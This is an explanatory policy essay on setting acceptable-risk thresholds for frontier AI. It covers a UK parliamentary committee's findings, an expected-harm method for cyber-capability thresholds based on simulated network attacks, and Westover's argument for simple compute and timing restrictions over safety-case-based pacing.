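**Elected government.** Britain has no law specifically for frontier AI safety. In September 2026 a House of Commons committee invited four AI companies to answer questions, including whether companies should be free to decide for themselves if their models need independent testing (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026). The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published that November, concludes that decisions about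 which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament".

The committee lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, beginning with the lack of a definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The AI Security Institute tests models only with their developers' cooperation and can't require access before release. Nobody is obliged to act when its assessment differs from the developer's. The committee wants legal powers to address both problems, among many other changes.

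Britain already has published limits on tolerable risk in other industries, so a limit for AI would have precedent. But most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and a British limit can't stop a foreign company from training a model or putting its weights online. Partly for that reason, the committee is also seeking evidence on an international convention. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many British regulators deal with some harms from AI, but no single body coordinates the regulators' work.

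Ministers would still need experts to turn an acceptable level of harm into test scores. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, from the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, recommends a narrow and flexible law that delegates technical details, including thresholds. Delegating the choice of test or the format of a report is sensible, but setting a threshold can amount to deciding how much harm to accept. The Dutch parliament avoided this problem by setting the acceptable flood probability itself and leaving the height of the dikes to engineers.

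### A common threshold based on expected harm

Whoever sets the margin will need a way to compare companies, because their current thresholds measure different things. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale", while OpenAI's refers to what a model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model could cross one threshold without crossing the other. Anterola and colleagues try to translate both into expected harm, as Clymer and colleagues did for a single developer's safeguards.

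They calculate the extra harm from each type of attack in much the same way and add up the results. They then multiply the total by an exposure factor. This factor is 1 when anyone can use the model over the internet, is lower when only vetted users have access, and can be higher when anyone can download the weights.

They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year without AI. For a model about as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, they calculate that exposure would have to fall to about 1.5% of its level under public access to keep the extra harm below $1 billion a year. This implies that public access would add roughly $67 billion a year in harm, and that a trusted-access scheme would have to prevent 98.5% of it.

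The 1.5% is an illustration, since the researchers chose most of the inputs themselves. The $500 billion estimate also has a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If the extra harm is proportional to that figure, the permitted exposure could range from about 7.5% down to 0.75%. Public access fails at both ends, so that result is fairly robust within the model. Whether a particular trusted-access scheme passes depends heavily on the assumptions.

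The researchers took the $1 billion figure from SB 53, where it refers to damage from a single incident. They apply it to a yearly total, which could consist of thousands of ordinary frauds, none of which would count as a catastrophe under the law. They acknowledge the mismatch and use the figure only as a reference point. California's legislators never decided that extra cybercrime below $1 billion a year would be acceptable, so someone still has to choose the limit.

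Their proposed minimum threshold for hacking uses a simulated corporate network instead of these dollar figures. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, and stronger safeguards are required once a model is shown to complete the whole attack even once. No model up to February 2026 did so. Of two models released in April, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 at first and 6 of 10 in a later evaluation.

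The strictness of an "ever succeeds" threshold depends on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row, and about a 4% chance of failing thirty times. Models also do better when they have more computing power to work for longer. Anterola and colleagues therefore want the number of attempts and the computing budget fixed beforehand. They also propose higher thresholds for finding software flaws and for breaking into well-defended targets. These higher thresholds matter more now that models have beaten much harder test networks.

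The method didn't produce a number for biological weapons because the evidence was too thin. For the automation of AI research, the researchers stopped using expected harm and instead proposed watching for a break in the trend of AI progress. These thresholds are all meant as minimums that a company could exceed. No existing body can enforce them across companies, though the researchers suggest that the EU code or a successor to SB 53 might provide a way to do so.

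### The case against pacing AI by safety cases

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that a better threshold would be enough. He criticises a plan that would require a company to argue convincingly that a model is safe before deploying it, and to halt development if outside auditors are unconvinced.

His main worry is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under heavy pressure to let progress continue. He expects them to give dangerous models a stamp of approval. Regulators might also favour some companies for reasons unrelated to safety.

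He also warns that the plan might pause AI for too long, delaying its benefits or letting an adversary build powerful AI first. Unreliable auditors could make both mistakes, approving too much in some cases and pausing too long in others, but Westover considers an overlong pause the smaller problem.

He would not be satisfied even by a perfect test of whether a deployment was dangerous, because thieves could steal a company's methods before it deployed anything. A company that promised to stop later would also be less believable than one that stopped now, and the pause might come too suddenly for countries to coordinate. He compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and intending to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks.

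These last objections are strongest against safety cases that cover only deployment. OpenAI's guidelines already call for structured safety documents before a major training run continues, and the EU code requires protection against theft throughout a model's life. The objection about unprincipled judgement is harder to answer, because both Anthropic and Buhl et al. have conceded that important parts of the method are still missing.

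As a stopgap, Westover prefers simple restrictions. Companies might have to wait six months before using a new model for AI research, or limit the computing power they spend on that research, perhaps to 10% of its level at the end of 2026. Auditors could check such rules without deciding whether a model was safe. The six-month wait would act much like a compute buffer. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, the models doing the research would have about a third of the effective compute of the newest ones.

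Defenders of flexible regulation reply that fixed rules become outdated. OpenAI argues that governments should adopt the safeguards people agree on today, learn from experience and strengthen the rules as capabilities grow. Singer and colleagues and the Tony Blair Institute argue similarly. They are discussing regulation in general, but the point applies to safety cases, which can address a new danger without waiting for a new law. For example, if efficiency triples in a year, a company capped at 10% of its old computing power can do as much research as it previously could with 30%. A good safety case would have to account for that gain, while the cap would stay the same until someone changed it.

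This is a strong argument for revising rules often, but a weaker one for letting auditors decide without written criteria. It also assumes that regulators will have time to learn from experience, which Westover doubts. A government could impose a cap first and relax it for companies whose safety cases met published criteria, much as spacecraft engineers reduce their uncertainty factor when they have better evidence. The SAFE AI Act would let a regulator try this by giving it the power to limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and to test them against government standards. The regulator would still have to decide how good a safety case must be before raising the limit.
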